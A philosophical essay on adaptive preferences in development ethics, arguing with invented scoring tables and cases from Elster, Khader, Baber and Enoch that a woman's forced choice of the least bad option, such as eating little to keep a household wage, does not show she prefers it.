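# Forced Tradeoffs and Adaptive Choice: Why Taking the Least Bad Option Does Not Show a Preference for It

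## Choice, preference and the idea of adaptive preferences

An adaptive preference is, broadly, a preference that limited options or deprivation have shaped and that helps to keep the person deprived. The term comes from philosophy and is now common in development ethics, the study of what makes social and economic development worth having. Writers in that field apply it to people who seem to accept, or even want, conditions that harm them. In a typical case, a woman and her husband live on his wage, which does not buy enough food for two. He will lose his job if he eats too little, so only he eats enough.

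An onlooker might conclude from her choice that she prefers small meals, that she cares more about her husband's health than her own, or that she thinks a wife deserves less food than a man. Or they might conclude only that she would rather go hungry in a household with an income than in one without. The difference matters because someone might try to change her mind if she believes that wives deserve less, but changing her mind would do nothing for her if she is simply short of food.

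Answering the question requires definitions of four terms. An *option set*, or menu, contains the options that a person can take, or believes she can take, when she chooses. For a traveller who has missed the last train, it may contain a taxi and a long walk. A *choice* is the taking of one of these options, as when the traveller gets into the taxi. A *preference* is a ranking of one option above another, such as tea above coffee. A *desire* is a favourable attitude to a thing itself, such as the wish for a swim on a hot day, and requires no comparison. A patient with a bad tooth may therefore prefer a filling to an extraction without desiring either.

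### Reading preferences from choices

Economists infer what people prefer from what they do. If a person took one thing when she could have had another, they conclude that she ranks the thing she took above the thing she left. This ranking is her *revealed preference*. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* contrasts this method with older models of utility, which began with preference, gave it a definite content such as pleasure, and derived choice from it. Revealed preference theory begins with choice and treats a preference ordering as a formal representation of choice behaviour. On this approach, consistency is a property of the choices themselves, whatever the motives behind them.

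Part of the attraction was scientific. In 1949 Ian Little called the new formulation "scientifically more respectable" because it could explain consistent behaviour without appeal to anything except behaviour. Nuno Martins recounts that the economist Amartya Sen quoted this remark in his own discussion of the theory. Purchases, jobs and clinic visits leave records that researchers can check, unlike states of mind, which nobody can observe. The method also appeals to policy-makers because they can go by what people choose, without telling people what they ought to want or relying on answers they may have given out of politeness or fear.

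However, a review of Serene Khader's book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* calls it a familiar point that revealed preferences show how a person ranks the available options, but not how she would rank unavailable ones. The hungry woman can feed her husband properly, or she can eat more herself and put his job at risk. Enough food for both is not among her options, so her conduct does not show where she would rank it.

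A second assumption, easily confused with the first, is that people are better off the more their preferences are satisfied. Someone could accept that choices reveal preferences and still deny that satisfying those preferences makes for a good life. The literature on adaptive preferences began as a criticism of this second assumption.

### The fox and the grapes

Jon Elster opens his chapter on adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983) with La Fontaine's version of the fable of the fox and the grapes. A fox almost dead with hunger sees ripe-looking grapes high on a trellis. He would gladly eat them, but he can't reach them, so he declares them too green and fit only for louts. La Fontaine ends by asking whether this wasn't better than complaining.

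The social theorist Elster thought the fox posed a problem for versions of utilitarianism that equate welfare with the satisfaction of wants. Utilitarianism is the view that policies should produce as much welfare as possible. Suppose a utilitarian deciding who gets the grapes leaves the fox out. To find how much welfare this loses, the utilitarian asks how much the fox wanted them. The fox thought the grapes were sour and did not want them at all, so by this measure excluding him loses no welfare. But he thought them sour only because he was already convinced that he would never have them. The exclusion produced the attitude that the utilitarian now cites to show that the exclusion did no harm. Elster named this process adaptive preference formation and the resulting preferences adaptive preferences. In an earlier essay, *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants*, he held that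 the problem arises for every variety of utilitarianism, whether it judges single acts or general rules and whether it counts total or average welfare.

Elster's concept is narrow. Ingrid Robeyns explains in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* that the process is unconscious and relieves the discomfort of wanting what one cannot have. The concept also makes no reference to any objective standard of well-being. A rich man who comes to despise the club that turned him down would have an adaptive preference in this sense, although he has lost very little. The hungry woman would not have one if she still wants her dinner, because her desire has not adjusted to what she can get.

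### Sen and Nussbaum on satisfied preferences

Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the fable's idea to the study of poverty. In passages that Robeyns quotes, Sen argues that a sense of what is feasible influences "what we dare to desire and what we are pained not to get". A person who is ill, badly fed and without shelter may have learned to want only what is realistic and to enjoy "small mercies", and can then score high on a scale of happiness or fulfilled desire.

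Adaptive preferences matter to anyone who has to measure development. If a government judges its programmes by how far people have what they want, the score can be high because people have been given what they lacked or because they have stopped wanting it. The score alone doesn't show which has happened. A government that relies on it may even direct help away from the poorest, if they have lowered their hopes the furthest, and towards better-off people who are still disappointed.

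Nussbaum's examples of adaptive preferences are mostly about women. Serene Khader's chapter in the *Routledge Handbook of Development Ethics* (2019) cites one of them, a woman who earns less than a man for harder work and sees no reason to protest. In Nussbaum's account, as Robeyns summarises it, people have adaptive preferences when they do not want the things on her list of central human capabilities because injustice, oppression, ignorance or unreflective habit has deformed their preferences. Unlike Elster's concept, hers refers to what is good for people and does not require sour grapes, so the woman on low pay can have adaptive preferences even if she never hoped for more. Nussbaum also wrote on the subject in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), her contribution to a symposium on Sen's philosophy.

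Both authors used the objection to argue for the capability approach, which measures how well people live by what they are able to do and be, such as eat properly or go to school. Khader observes that other theories can also accommodate the objection, as long as they do not define the good wholly as the fulfilment of existing wants. The capability approach does not fully escape the difficulty either. Robeyns points out that a group with low expectations may leave important items off a list of capabilities that it draws up democratically. A woman may also pass up a real opportunity because she thinks it is not for her, and an observer who respects her agency will then record a free decision.

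The evidence on how often deprivation lowers people's wants is mixed. Robeyns reports an analysis by Tania Burchardt of a British survey that follows people born in 1970. Among sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they did. That pattern fits adaptation, but it would also fit a teenager who badly wanted to study and judged that her family could not do without her wage. David Clark reviewed findings from development studies and thought they gave the adaptation argument only limited support.

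A dispute about food in South Asia comes close to the case of the hungry woman. Sen had written that women there had absorbed the belief that they deserved less food than men. The economist Bina Agarwal replied, in work that Khader recounts, that many such women were eating in secret. They held clandestine picnics or faked spirit possession to get forbidden foods. They acted the good wife in front of their husbands because their long-term access to food and much else depended on the men's favour. In public they behaved as if they thought they deserved less, but they seem not to have believed it. Agarwal's examples do not refute Sen's argument about measurement, since a measure based on wants would still fail for a person who really had stopped wanting food. They do show how hard it is to identify such a person from outside.

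### Khader's definition

If adaptive preferences are a reason to distrust what people seem to want, the term cannot cover every preference that fits a person's circumstances, because nearly everyone's preferences do. Khader gives two harmless examples: a musician who plays the oud rather than the sitar because of where she was born, and someone who gives up baseball for swimming after moving near a lake.

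Many philosophers see adaptive preferences as failures of autonomy. In their view, an adaptive preference does not properly belong to the person, perhaps because she has never reflected on it. This view is appealing because it avoids telling anyone what is good for her. Khader rejects it for two reasons. First, people often reflect carefully on preferences that perpetuate their own deprivation and endorse them as part of a plan of life. Second, many unreflective preferences, such as choosing strawberries instead of yogurt, are no cause for concern.

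She looks to flourishing instead. Flourishing here means a life that reaches a basic level in such domains as nutrition, safety, education and social standing. Khader keeps the notion deliberately vague and minimal, and wants people from different cultures to settle its content by discussion. In her book of 2011 she defines what she calls *inappropriately adaptive preferences* by three conditions:

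1. The preference is inconsistent with basic flourishing.
2. The person formed it in conditions that do not support basic flourishing.
3. We believe that she might be persuaded to change it if she examined it critically and lived in better conditions.

The oud player does not meet the first condition of the definition. A poor girl with no ambition to go to secondary school probably fits the definition, whether or not she ever wanted to go. Unlike Elster's account, the definition does not require an unconscious mechanism or imply that the preference is irrational. According to the review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Khader also avoids saying that bad conditions *cause* the preference, because she does not want to portray people who have it as mere victims of their circumstances.

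Her own statements of the third condition vary a little. Robeyns quotes a version from a few pages later in the same book, which says that we do not think the person would have formed the preference in good conditions. That version concerns how the person came to have the preference, while the version in the list concerns what she would do about it now. A preference can meet one version but not the other. In a fairer society, a woman might never have come to accept a subordinate place, but after decades of building her life around it, she might still hold on to it.

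They do not seem to diverge for the hungry woman. She eats less than her health requires, which meets the first condition, and her household cannot feed two adults, which meets the second. She would presumably eat more if there were enough food in the house, and she would never have begun to go without in better conditions. Her behaviour therefore appears to fit Khader's definition very well, provided that it expresses a preference at all.

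Usage in the field makes that proviso easy to overlook. Khader's chapter introduces adaptive preferences as "attitudes, desires, and behaviors", a description broad enough to cover the woman's small meals without further argument. Khader herself warns that people who seem indifferent to one good may be weighing it against another when they cannot have both, and she does not assume that such a woman places no value on food. Still, she counts tradeoffs forced by circumstances as a sub-type of adaptive preference.

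Others have doubted that forced tradeoffs count as adaptive preferences. The reviewer of Khader's book asked why such preferences should be called adaptive when they might simply be choices made under bad conditions, and thought the distinction between choice and preference deserved closer scrutiny. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs*, a thesis about cases such as a mother who cannot feed her daughter and sees marriage to a man with money as the girl's way to survive, argues for a revised definition that excludes forced tradeoffs. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice*, an article published online by Cambridge University Press in 2020, supports Khader's general approach but argues for replacing the word "preferences" with separate terms for beliefs, choices, desires and values. That proposal puts the proviso in doubt, because the hungry woman's behaviour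 may not be a preference of this kind.

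## What makes a tradeoff forced

The hungry woman gives up food to keep a wage coming into the house. In 2013 Khader called such acts forced tradeoffs. A person faces a forced tradeoff when she cannot reach a threshold of welfare in every domain of her life, so she gives up welfare in some domains to secure it in others. The threshold is the basic level that defines flourishing.

On this account, whether a tradeoff is forced depends on all the options a person has. Two women may eat the same small lunch, one because there is no more food and the other because she is on a diet. An observer can't tell the two cases apart without knowing what else each woman could have had.

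### Scoring the options

Suppose an observer scores each option from 0 to 10 on nutrition, income and social standing, and treats 5 as the basic level for each. The scores below are invented and cover the month ahead. The hungry woman lives in a village where people look down on wives who go out to work. A second woman lives in a town where wages are higher and the neighbours are more tolerant.

| Menu | Option | Nutrition | Income | Social standing |
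|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village | Eat little, so that her husband keeps his job | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Village | Eat enough herself, so that he loses his job | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Village | Go out to work | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Town | Live on her husband's wage | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Town | Go out to work | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Town | Grow vegetables and sell some of them | 9 | 6 | 6 |

Every option in the village falls below the basic level of 5 in at least one domain, so the woman there must go without enough food, enough money or a tolerable place among her neighbours. The woman in the town also has to give something up, since going out to work would earn her the most but lose her some respect, and she may find the decision hard. But this is an ordinary compromise, because she will reach the basic level in all three domains whatever she does.

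In symbols, let *x_d* be the score of option *x* in domain *d*, and let *t_d* be the basic level in that domain. A menu forces a tradeoff when it meets two conditions:

1. For every option *x* there is at least one domain *d* in which *x_d* < *t_d*.
2. There are two options, each of which reaches the basic level in a domain where the other misses it.

Without the second condition, there would be no tradeoff. If a famine leaves a person equally short of food whatever she does, and affects nothing else in her life, she is deprived but does not sacrifice one domain for another.

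Whether a tradeoff is forced depends on the score in each domain, not on the total. Suppose the village woman gets a fourth option, paid sewing that she can do at home, which scores 5 in each domain. Its total is 15, the same as for eating little or going out to work, but she no longer has to go without anything basic. A surplus in one domain doesn't cancel a shortfall in another. If her earnings from going out to work could win back her neighbours' respect, that option's score for social standing would already be higher. If she goes on eating little once she knows about the sewing, her options no longer force her to, and an observer would have to look for another reason.

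### Trading away another person's welfare

In *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs*, a mother who cannot feed her daughter marries her off at ten. She knows that child marriage harms girls, and she does not think it is good for her daughter to marry so young.

Unlike the hungry woman, who gives up her own food, this mother gives up her daughter's safety and schooling, which makes the definition harder to apply. If the definition concerns only the chooser's own welfare, it could have the odd result that the mother's tradeoff is not forced. She has one fewer person to feed after the wedding, so the marriage might bring her up to the basic level in every domain and therefore count as an acceptable option.

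Judged by the daughter's welfare, the tradeoff is forced, as expected, because no option reaches the basic level in all of nutrition, safety and education. At home she falls below it in nutrition, and as a child bride she falls below it in safety and education. However, the daughter does not make the choice.

A simple repair is to score the welfare of everyone the chooser is responsible for. A menu would then force a tradeoff when no option brings all of them to the basic level in every domain. This fits the mother, and it fits the hungry woman too, since her husband also has to eat. But it leaves a doubt about motive that does not arise when people give up only their own welfare. A mother who sends her daughter away does not have to live in the marriage herself and may gain from it, so an onlooker can reasonably ask whether she acted for the girl's survival or the family's relief. The thesis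 removes this doubt by stipulating what the mother knows and thinks, but a visitor to a real household cannot stipulate these things.

### Bad by whose standard?

Khader's threshold comes from an account of flourishing, so an observer can apply it without asking whether the person minds. Laura Engel, who proposed separate terms for adaptive beliefs, choices, desires and values, starts from the chooser's own view. By Engel's definition, a person makes an adaptive choice when she chooses among options she sees as undesirable, even if she would take a better one were it available. The two standards give the same result for a hungry woman who wants her dinner, but not for everyone.

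Suppose a man inherits two large houses and must sell one to pay the tax. He loves both and would be miserable selling either. By Khader's standard, this is not a forced tradeoff, because he will remain far above the basic level in every domain. If a tradeoff counted as forced whenever the chooser found all the options undesirable, he would be in the same group as the hungry woman.

Now suppose the village woman believes that wives deserve less food than their husbands. Her three options have the same scores as before, but she sees nothing undesirable in eating little. She still faces a forced tradeoff by Khader's standard, though she is not making an adaptive choice by Engel's, because she approves of the option she takes. Her belief does not change how much food the house has, so it would be strange to say that it frees her from the tradeoff.

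*Oppressive Double Binds* (Hirji 2021) gives a similar reason for using an objective standard in a related case. A woman can shave her legs and conform to a norm about how women should look, or refuse and risk insults. Hirji thinks both options work against her interests even if she has absorbed the norm so fully that she feels no conflict. Otherwise, people could escape such situations merely by adapting their preferences to them.

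Still, observers make mistakes that the chooser would not. Khader (2017), in *Transnational Feminisms, Nonideal Theory, and "Other" Women's Power*, imagines someone from a place where most people eat rice, who might argue that people are morally entitled to rice when what they need is adequate nutrition. She also draws on Joan Scott's work to argue that, in the French dispute over Muslim headscarves, many French people thought gender justice required the public display of women's bodies because that display was familiar to them. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists "confusing difference with deprivation" among the mistakes that Khader's book warns against. In the scored example, this mistake is most likely in the column for social standing. An outsider might give a veiled woman 3 where her neighbours would give her 8, though the same outsider could probably tell whether she had enough to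 eat.

Neither standard can replace the other, because they test for different things. A carefully applied account of flourishing can show whether a person's circumstances deny her a basic level of welfare, but not whether she took her option reluctantly. The woman who thinks wives deserve less faces a forced tradeoff, but she does not think she is settling for the least bad option.

### Every menu is limited

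*Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* describes a forced tradeoff as one in which a person makes a decision because of a limited option set. Taken literally, this covers nearly every decision anyone makes, so it doesn't single out any particular group of people. Even a billionaire can't live in two cities at once or have more than 24 hours in a day. Narayan (2002), in *Minds of Their Own*, observes that much of what people want comes in "mixed bundles", so they have to accept some things they dislike to get the things they value.

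The threshold resolves this objection because it concerns what the limits put out of reach. A graduate with two good job offers has only two options, but either job will support her. A labourer may have fifty employers to choose from and still face a forced tradeoff, because none of them pays enough to live on.

The feminist philosopher Marilyn Frye, whose work Hirji builds on, answered the same objection differently. She granted that everyone meets frustrations and barriers, but proposed asking who builds and maintains a barrier and who benefits from it. A man may find it hard to enter a career that people regard as women's work, but in Frye's view men maintain that barrier for the benefit of men. Her test identifies oppression, so it would exclude a farmer ruined by drought, whom the threshold would include because it measures deprivation regardless of cause.

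The threshold is partly arbitrary. If the observer lowers the basic level of nutrition from 5 to 3, eating little becomes acceptable and the village woman no longer faces a forced tradeoff, although she is as hungry as before. Removing social standing from the list has the same effect, because going out to work then meets the basic level in every remaining domain. The period also matters, because eating enough herself scores 6 for nutrition over a month but would score lower over a year without a wage.

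Observers have less freedom to set the line in some domains than in others. They cannot decide how much food an adult needs to stay healthy, but what counts as a tolerable social standing depends heavily on the place. The exact line also matters little for people whose options fall far below any plausible one. A greater weakness is that the test is all or nothing. A score of 4 counts as a failure just as a score of 0 does, so assessing how badly off a person is also requires measuring how far below the line she falls.

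### Threats and moral dilemmas

A robber who demands "your money or your life" also leaves his victim with only bad options. Unlike poverty or drought, he worsens her options on purpose, to get her to take one of them. A moment earlier she could have kept both her money and her life, and he could restore that option by walking away.

A threat doesn't have to push anyone below a threshold either. A rich woman who hands her purse to a robber will still have food, a home and an income, so the robber has coerced her without forcing a tradeoff in Khader's sense. If the purse held a poor woman's rent for the month, the robber would be both coercing her and forcing a tradeoff.

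Narayan thinks a choice should count as autonomous if a normal adult makes it without serious cognitive or emotional impairment and without literal coercion by others. This holds even if the person is under considerable social pressure and has only one option she finds morally acceptable. By this test, the hungry woman chooses autonomously and the robber's victim does not.

Other writers use "coercion" more broadly. Hirji recounts the philosopher Ann Cudd's argument that inequalities can make it rational for women to choose lower-paid occupations, which keeps the inequalities going. Cudd regards this as a kind of coercion. Hirji is reluctant to extend the concept to double binds, because debates about consent and paternalism depend on it. If every oppressive choice were coerced, women would be coerced whenever they decided how to wear their hair. The narrow use also has a drawback, since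 hunger can limit a person's choices as much as a gun can.

Fifty-two countries ban forced marriage, and human rights conventions require the free and full consent of both parties. McCabe, Stickle and Baumeister argue in *Forced Marriage and Modern Slavery* that consent can be so constrained that a marriage is a "choiceless choice", even where the law would not consider it forced. A court that checks only whether a woman consented could therefore overlook one who agreed to marry because she had no other way to live.

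In a moral dilemma, duties conflict. A doctor with one dose of medicine and two dying patients will fail one of them whatever she does, but her own welfare is not in question. A man who lives alone and can't afford both food and heating faces a forced tradeoff, but he wrongs nobody by choosing food. The mother of the ten-year-old faces both a dilemma and a forced tradeoff. She owes her daughter food and protection and cannot provide both, so she may feel that she has wronged the girl even if she took the best option available.

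### Oppressive double binds

Hirji begins with an untenured professor who is the only woman and the only person of colour on her philosophy department's faculty. Students from under-represented groups come to her for support. If she mentors them, she helps diversify the field, but she loses time for research and reinforces a system that places this work on people like her. If she refuses, she helps preserve a profession in which people like her are rare.

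In what Hirji calls an oppressive double bind, a member of an oppressed group has to choose between cooperating with an oppressive norm and resisting it, and either choice reinforces, to some degree, the structures that oppress her. If she cooperates, she gains some security or advancement but also strengthens the system that controls her access to them. If she resists, she is likely to face punishment, which leaves her less able to resist in future. Her failure may also confirm others' beliefs about her group that her success would have challenged.

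Hirji argues that a double bind is more than a choice with no good options. She contrasts the professor with a white male politician who would lose votes by speaking up for mistreated asylum seekers. He has to weigh his career against a moral good. But he does not belong to the oppressed group, so his defeat, unlike the professor's failure, would not in itself set back the struggle against oppression.

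In a double bind, the damage extends to the good that the person was trying to secure. This does not happen in the scored example, where the village woman gives up food for a household income and her hunger does not reduce that income. A double bind also need not involve a forced tradeoff, since the professor may have ample food, money and safety throughout. A farmer in a drought may face a forced tradeoff with no double bind.

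The phrase "to some degree" is the weak point in Hirji's definition. Many acts in an unjust society reinforce its injustice a little, so the condition is easy to meet. Hirji herself accepts that resistance can make meaningful progress on balance. The concept therefore explains more when the self-inflicted damage is large.

### Bargains with patriarchy

Women who comply with norms that harm them often get something in return. *Bargaining with Patriarchy* (Kandiyoti, 1988) uses the term "patriarchal bargain" for the constraints within which a society's women work out how to become more secure. Under "classic patriarchy," which Kandiyoti locates in North Africa, the Muslim Middle East, and South and East Asia, a girl marries young into a household headed by her husband's father. She is subordinate to all the men there and to her mother-in-law. When her sons marry, she gains authority over their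 wives and some security in old age.

A score for a single month would include the young bride's deprivation but not the benefit she expects decades later, which she may never receive. Kandiyoti writes that when poverty and new markets break up these households, younger women escape their mothers-in-law sooner, while the generation in between has already endured the hardship of the old bargain and cannot get the benefit.

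The terms of the bargain also depend on what women can do outside it. Kandiyoti cites a rice-growing scheme in Gambia that gave irrigated land and credit only to men. The women had their own customary crops, so their husbands had to pay them wages or lend them an irrigated plot in exchange for their labour. In the Mwea settlement in Kenya, women lost access to their own plots and had no control over the men's earnings. Wives there commonly left their husbands.

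Some of these bargains are forced tradeoffs. Kandiyoti reports that women in areas of classic patriarchy will stay in seclusion even when it causes economic hardship, because their family's status depends on it. A poor family may therefore give up a basic income to keep a basic social standing. A woman in a wealthy family may accept the same rule without falling below the income threshold, because her family can afford it.

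Narayan argues that women like the veiled Pirzadas she discusses choose a bundle of elements, some wanted and some unwanted, that they lack the power to separate. These women complain that the burqa makes them faint in the heat and trip into drains. But they also value their reputation in the community, and some use the burqa to slip off to the cinema without their husbands' knowledge. Narayan uses the idea of bargaining to reject two common pictures of women in other cultures: the "prisoner of patriarchy", who complies only because others force her, and the "dupe of patriarchy", who endorses every norm she follows.

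The hungry woman also takes a bundle, since she wants the wage but not the hunger that comes with it. Her case differs from that of a woman who finds her veil uncomfortable in two ways. The unwanted part of her bundle takes her below a basic level, and every other bundle available to her would also take her below a basic level in some domain.

Cesarano (2023), in *Patriarchal Bargains and Responsibility for Structural Injustice*, defines patriarchal bargains as self-interested tradeoffs that women make with their communities under gendered oppression. One of her examples is Lisa, who stays home with her child because her husband earns more. If the family is comfortable, Lisa has struck a bargain without facing a forced tradeoff. Cesarano (2026) narrows the definition to those of Hirji's double binds in which a woman intentionally complies for her own benefit although resisting would be morally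 better. This narrower definition suits an inquiry into whether such women are responsible for the norms they follow. It would leave out a young bride who has come to believe in the rules of her husband's household, even though Kandiyoti thinks the prospect of later authority encourages this belief.

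## The argument that she does not prefer what she takes

An aid worker who visits the hungry woman might note in his report that she prefers to eat little. Laura Engel, in *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice*, wants writers on development to stop using the word "preference" for acts like hers. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Preference is comparative. Anyone who prefers something prefers it to something else.
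2. The sentence "she prefers A", which names no alternative, suggests that she has a favourable attitude to A itself.
3. A person who finds all her options undesirable can take A without any favourable attitude to it.
4. Therefore "she prefers A" is a misleading description of such a person.

This conclusion is modest. It concerns the impression that a sentence gives, and it is compatible with the woman's having a definite ranking of her options. The aid worker could have written any of three sentences:

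| Sentence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| She prefers eating little. | Misleading, because it names no alternative |
| She prefers eating little to eating enough and losing her husband's wage. | True |
| She prefers eating little to eating enough and keeping her husband's wage. | False |

A reader who sees only the top sentence may well mistake it for the bottom one. The woman does have some preference, though, since she would eat little again tomorrow and could explain why. The sociologist Freese (2008) thinks "preference" is an especially sensible term for a world full of tradeoffs because the word implies alternatives. Engel worries that people use the word without mentioning the alternatives.

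### Jayamma, Vasanti and the women of Andhra Pradesh

H. E. Baber starts from the same premise for a different purpose. In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, Baber (2017) defends a form of utilitarianism based on preferences and complains that its critics treat "preference" and "desire" as synonyms. A person *i* can desire a single state of affairs *x*, written *D(i, x)*, but a preference always involves two, so *P(i, x, y)* means that *i* prefers *x* to *y*. Saying only that she prefers *x* is therefore incomplete, because it leaves out the alternative.

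If a person prefers *x* to *y* and gets *x*, she has satisfied that preference, even if she does not desire *x* and would rather have had many other things. Since almost anything is preferable to something worse, almost any life satisfies some preference. Baber concludes that preferences can only show which of two states is better for a person, not whether she is doing well. A woman who stays with a violent husband to avoid homelessness may be better off than she would be on the street, but she is still badly off.

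Baber applies this to two Indian women whom Nussbaum describes. Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and gave them no chance of promotion. She did not protest, and Nussbaum thought she seemed to have no sense that anyone was wronging her. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her. Baber writes out a ranking for each of them, from best to worst:

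| Rank | Jayamma | Vasanti |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A better job and no frustration | A home and basic necessities, with no beatings |
| 2 | Her present job and no frustration | A home and basic necessities, with occasional beatings |
| 3 | Her present job and constant frustration | No home or basic necessities, and no beatings |

Both women believed the top row was out of reach, so they settled for the middle one. In Baber's view, Jayamma looked at how life went for other women in her position, concluded that hers would go the same way, and saw no point in being upset about it.

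Vasanti's ranking shows how a person can prefer one thing to another and still choose the second, because the first comes only with something she dreads more. Vasanti preferred a life without beatings to a life with them, but she could escape the beatings only by becoming destitute, which she dreaded more. She chose to have a home and be beaten, although she would have chosen the home without the beatings if she could.

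She turned out to be wrong about her options. Her own family took her back, contrary to custom, and she left her husband. This is good evidence that she had ranked a home without beatings above a home with them all along. The evidence about Jayamma is weaker. Baber is confident that she would have jumped at a better job, but doesn't describe anyone offering her one. Baber also calls Nussbaum's account of what Jayamma believed about her rights "highly speculative", and the ranking in the table is open to the same complaint. The ranking is a reasonable guess, since few people want to do heavier work for less money, but Jayamma's silence would fit either account.

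Baber and Nussbaum also disagree about a group of severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about their situation until the government ran a consciousness-raising programme. They then went to the local government and demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum thought the programme had challenged their entrenched preferences. Baber thinks they had preferred clean water from the start, and that the programme persuaded them they could get it. She points out that not desiring something is different from desiring its absence, and she doubts that the women would ever have said they enjoyed their malnutrition or didn't like clean water.

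She is surely right about the water. But a woman might always have preferred clean water to dirty water and still have thought, before the programme, that it was not her place to demand it. The later protests would look the same whether the programme had changed that belief or only how likely she thought a demand was to succeed.

Nussbaum herself seems to have had doubts about the word. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* she calls Vasanti's putting up with abuse a "preference (if that's what we should call it)".

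### A preference over what?

Baber's rankings raise a question for anyone who claims to have found an adaptive preference. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, raises it using the example of a teenager with some talent for both music and philosophy. She would most like to be a great composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. When she discovers that she is nowhere near talented enough to compose great music, she takes up philosophy.

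The bad news about her music changed the teenager's options but not her ranking of them. She preferred philosophy to law before the news, and she still does. Philosophers often give cases like hers as standard examples of adaptive preference, but Enoch suspects that people call her preference adaptive only because of "our sloppy neglect to mention what she prefers philosophy over". For him, it would be adaptive in an interesting sense only if she came to prefer philosophy to composing, so that she would now choose philosophy even if she could have become a great composer.

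Enoch makes the same distinction about the fox. A fox that can't reach the grapes, admits that they are probably sweet, and leaves to look for other food has not adapted its preferences. It adapts them only if it convinces itself that it would not want the grapes even if it could have them. Enoch also doesn't count a fox that could get the grapes by a dangerous climb but decides against it. That fox has only learned that getting the grapes is dangerous, and would still rather have grapes than not, all else being equal.

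Enoch's other main example comes from John Stuart Mill, who discussed Mormon polygamy in 1859. Suppose a woman in such a community agrees to become a man's third wife. Her choice could express at least three different comparisons:

- She prefers being a third wife to being unmarried in that community. This may be perfectly rational, and Enoch does not regard it as adaptive in any interesting sense.
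- She prefers staying in the community to paying the price of leaving it, which might include losing her family and friends. Enoch says the same of this comparison, even if the price is unjust.
- She prefers being a third wife to living in a more equal society, and would do so even if such a society were open to her. Here it is more plausible to call her preference adaptive.

The wedding is the same in all three cases. Mill was more careful on this point than many later writers, because he named an alternative. In a passage Enoch quotes, he explains that women who have learned to think marriage indispensable may well choose "being one of several wives" over having no husband.

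*When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* (Pettigrew 2024) adds a case with the same structure as Vasanti's, in which a gay man living in a religious community that abhors his sexuality has relationships with women. If he merely prefers a relationship with a woman plus a place in the community to a relationship with a man plus expulsion, he has weighed two bundles, and his preference is not adaptive. It is adaptive only if he has come to prefer relationships with women regardless of his place in the community.

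Enoch's question also helps with women who go short of food. His own example is a woman who starves herself so that her husband and sons can eat well beyond their needs. In Pettigrew's version, there is more than enough food for everyone. A more equal division is physically possible, so an observer has some reason to ask whether she would reject it even if nobody punished her for eating. By contrast, the hungry woman's household cannot feed two adults on one wage, so her small meals are no evidence of how she would divide the food if there were enough for everyone.

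Enoch keeps the word that Engel wants to replace. He says he is just as concerned with adaptive choices, decisions and consent, and uses "adaptive preferences" as shorthand for all of them. He also mentions the idea that an adaptive choice is one motivated by an adaptive preference. This is nearly the opposite of Engel's use, in which a person can make an adaptive choice even though her preferences have not adapted. If the fox leaves hungry, still thinks the grapes are sweet and dislikes everything else on offer, it makes an adaptive choice by Engel's definition but not by the one Enoch mentions.

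### What listeners take from "she wants to"

The premise that "she prefers A" suggests a favourable attitude to A is a claim about language, and linguists have studied a similar verb, "want". In an example that the linguist Irene Heim published in 1992, a speaker says that she wants to teach on Tuesdays and Thursdays next semester. She would rather not teach at all, but her sentence is still true because she takes it for granted that she will have to teach and is only comparing timetables.

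A colleague who is drawing up the timetable will understand her, but somebody who overhears the remark and doesn't know that she has to teach may think she is keen on it. She leaves out the comparison that makes the remark true, so the listener has to supply it.

This supports Engel's premise but also limits it, because the words mislead only a listener who doesn't know the speaker's options. If everybody in the village knows there isn't enough food for two, a neighbour can say the woman prefers to eat little and no one will think she likes being hungry. The words are more likely to mislead in an aid report or a table of survey results, because many of the readers have never seen the village.

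In another of Heim's examples, a speaker says that she wants the weekend to last forever, although she knows it will be over in a few hours. A speaker can therefore use "want" to rank only the options she thinks are open, as in the teaching example, or to include ones she thinks are impossible. The hungry woman could truthfully say both that she wants to eat little, given what the household earns, and that she wants to eat properly. An interviewer who recorded only one of these answers would miss part of what she thinks.

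"Prefer" may mislead less than "want", since a listener can more naturally ask "to what?". But the literature on development mostly uses the noun "preference". "Her preference for small meals" sounds more complete than "she prefers small meals", and much more like the name of a taste.

### Objections and replies

Some philosophers use "preference" for attitudes that involve no comparison, which would make Engel's first premise false as a claim about how people use the word. Pettigrew describes a lesbian in Britain in 2012, two years before she could legally marry a woman there. He says she forms an "absolute" preference to stay unmarried as well as a "comparative" preference for staying unmarried over getting married. If absolute preferences exist, "she prefers A" can be a complete statement.

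It is less clear what an absolute preference adds. It may be a favourable attitude to being unmarried, which this literature usually calls a desire. Or it may only look absolute because there are just two options, so everyone knows the alternative. Either way, the hungry woman need not have an absolute preference. She has no favourable attitude to small meals, and her alternatives are not obvious to a stranger. Pettigrew's usage is a reason to state the first premise as a proposal about how to use the word, rather than as a fact about how everyone uses it.

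Recording a woman's forced choice as a preference can affect what development workers do next. A more practical critic might call the dispute merely verbal, since these workers know that poor women don't enjoy hunger, but an official who records a preference may go on to look for something in the woman that needs changing. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* raises a related worry that classing the forced tradeoffs of people with few options as adaptive preferences risks testimonial injustice. Philosophers use this term for giving someone's word less credit than it deserves because of prejudice. The thesis recommends defining adaptive preferences as psychological traits that lead people into irrational or uninformed decisions. On that definition, if an official wrongly thinks a mother has such a trait, she will have trouble getting him to believe her when she says that she had no better choice.

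The critic still has a point, because the argument shows that "she prefers A" is incomplete, and the obvious remedy is to complete it. We can say "she prefers eating little to losing the wage" without misleading anyone. To justify dropping the word "prefers" altogether, Engel must also claim that writers have used it for several quite different states of mind.

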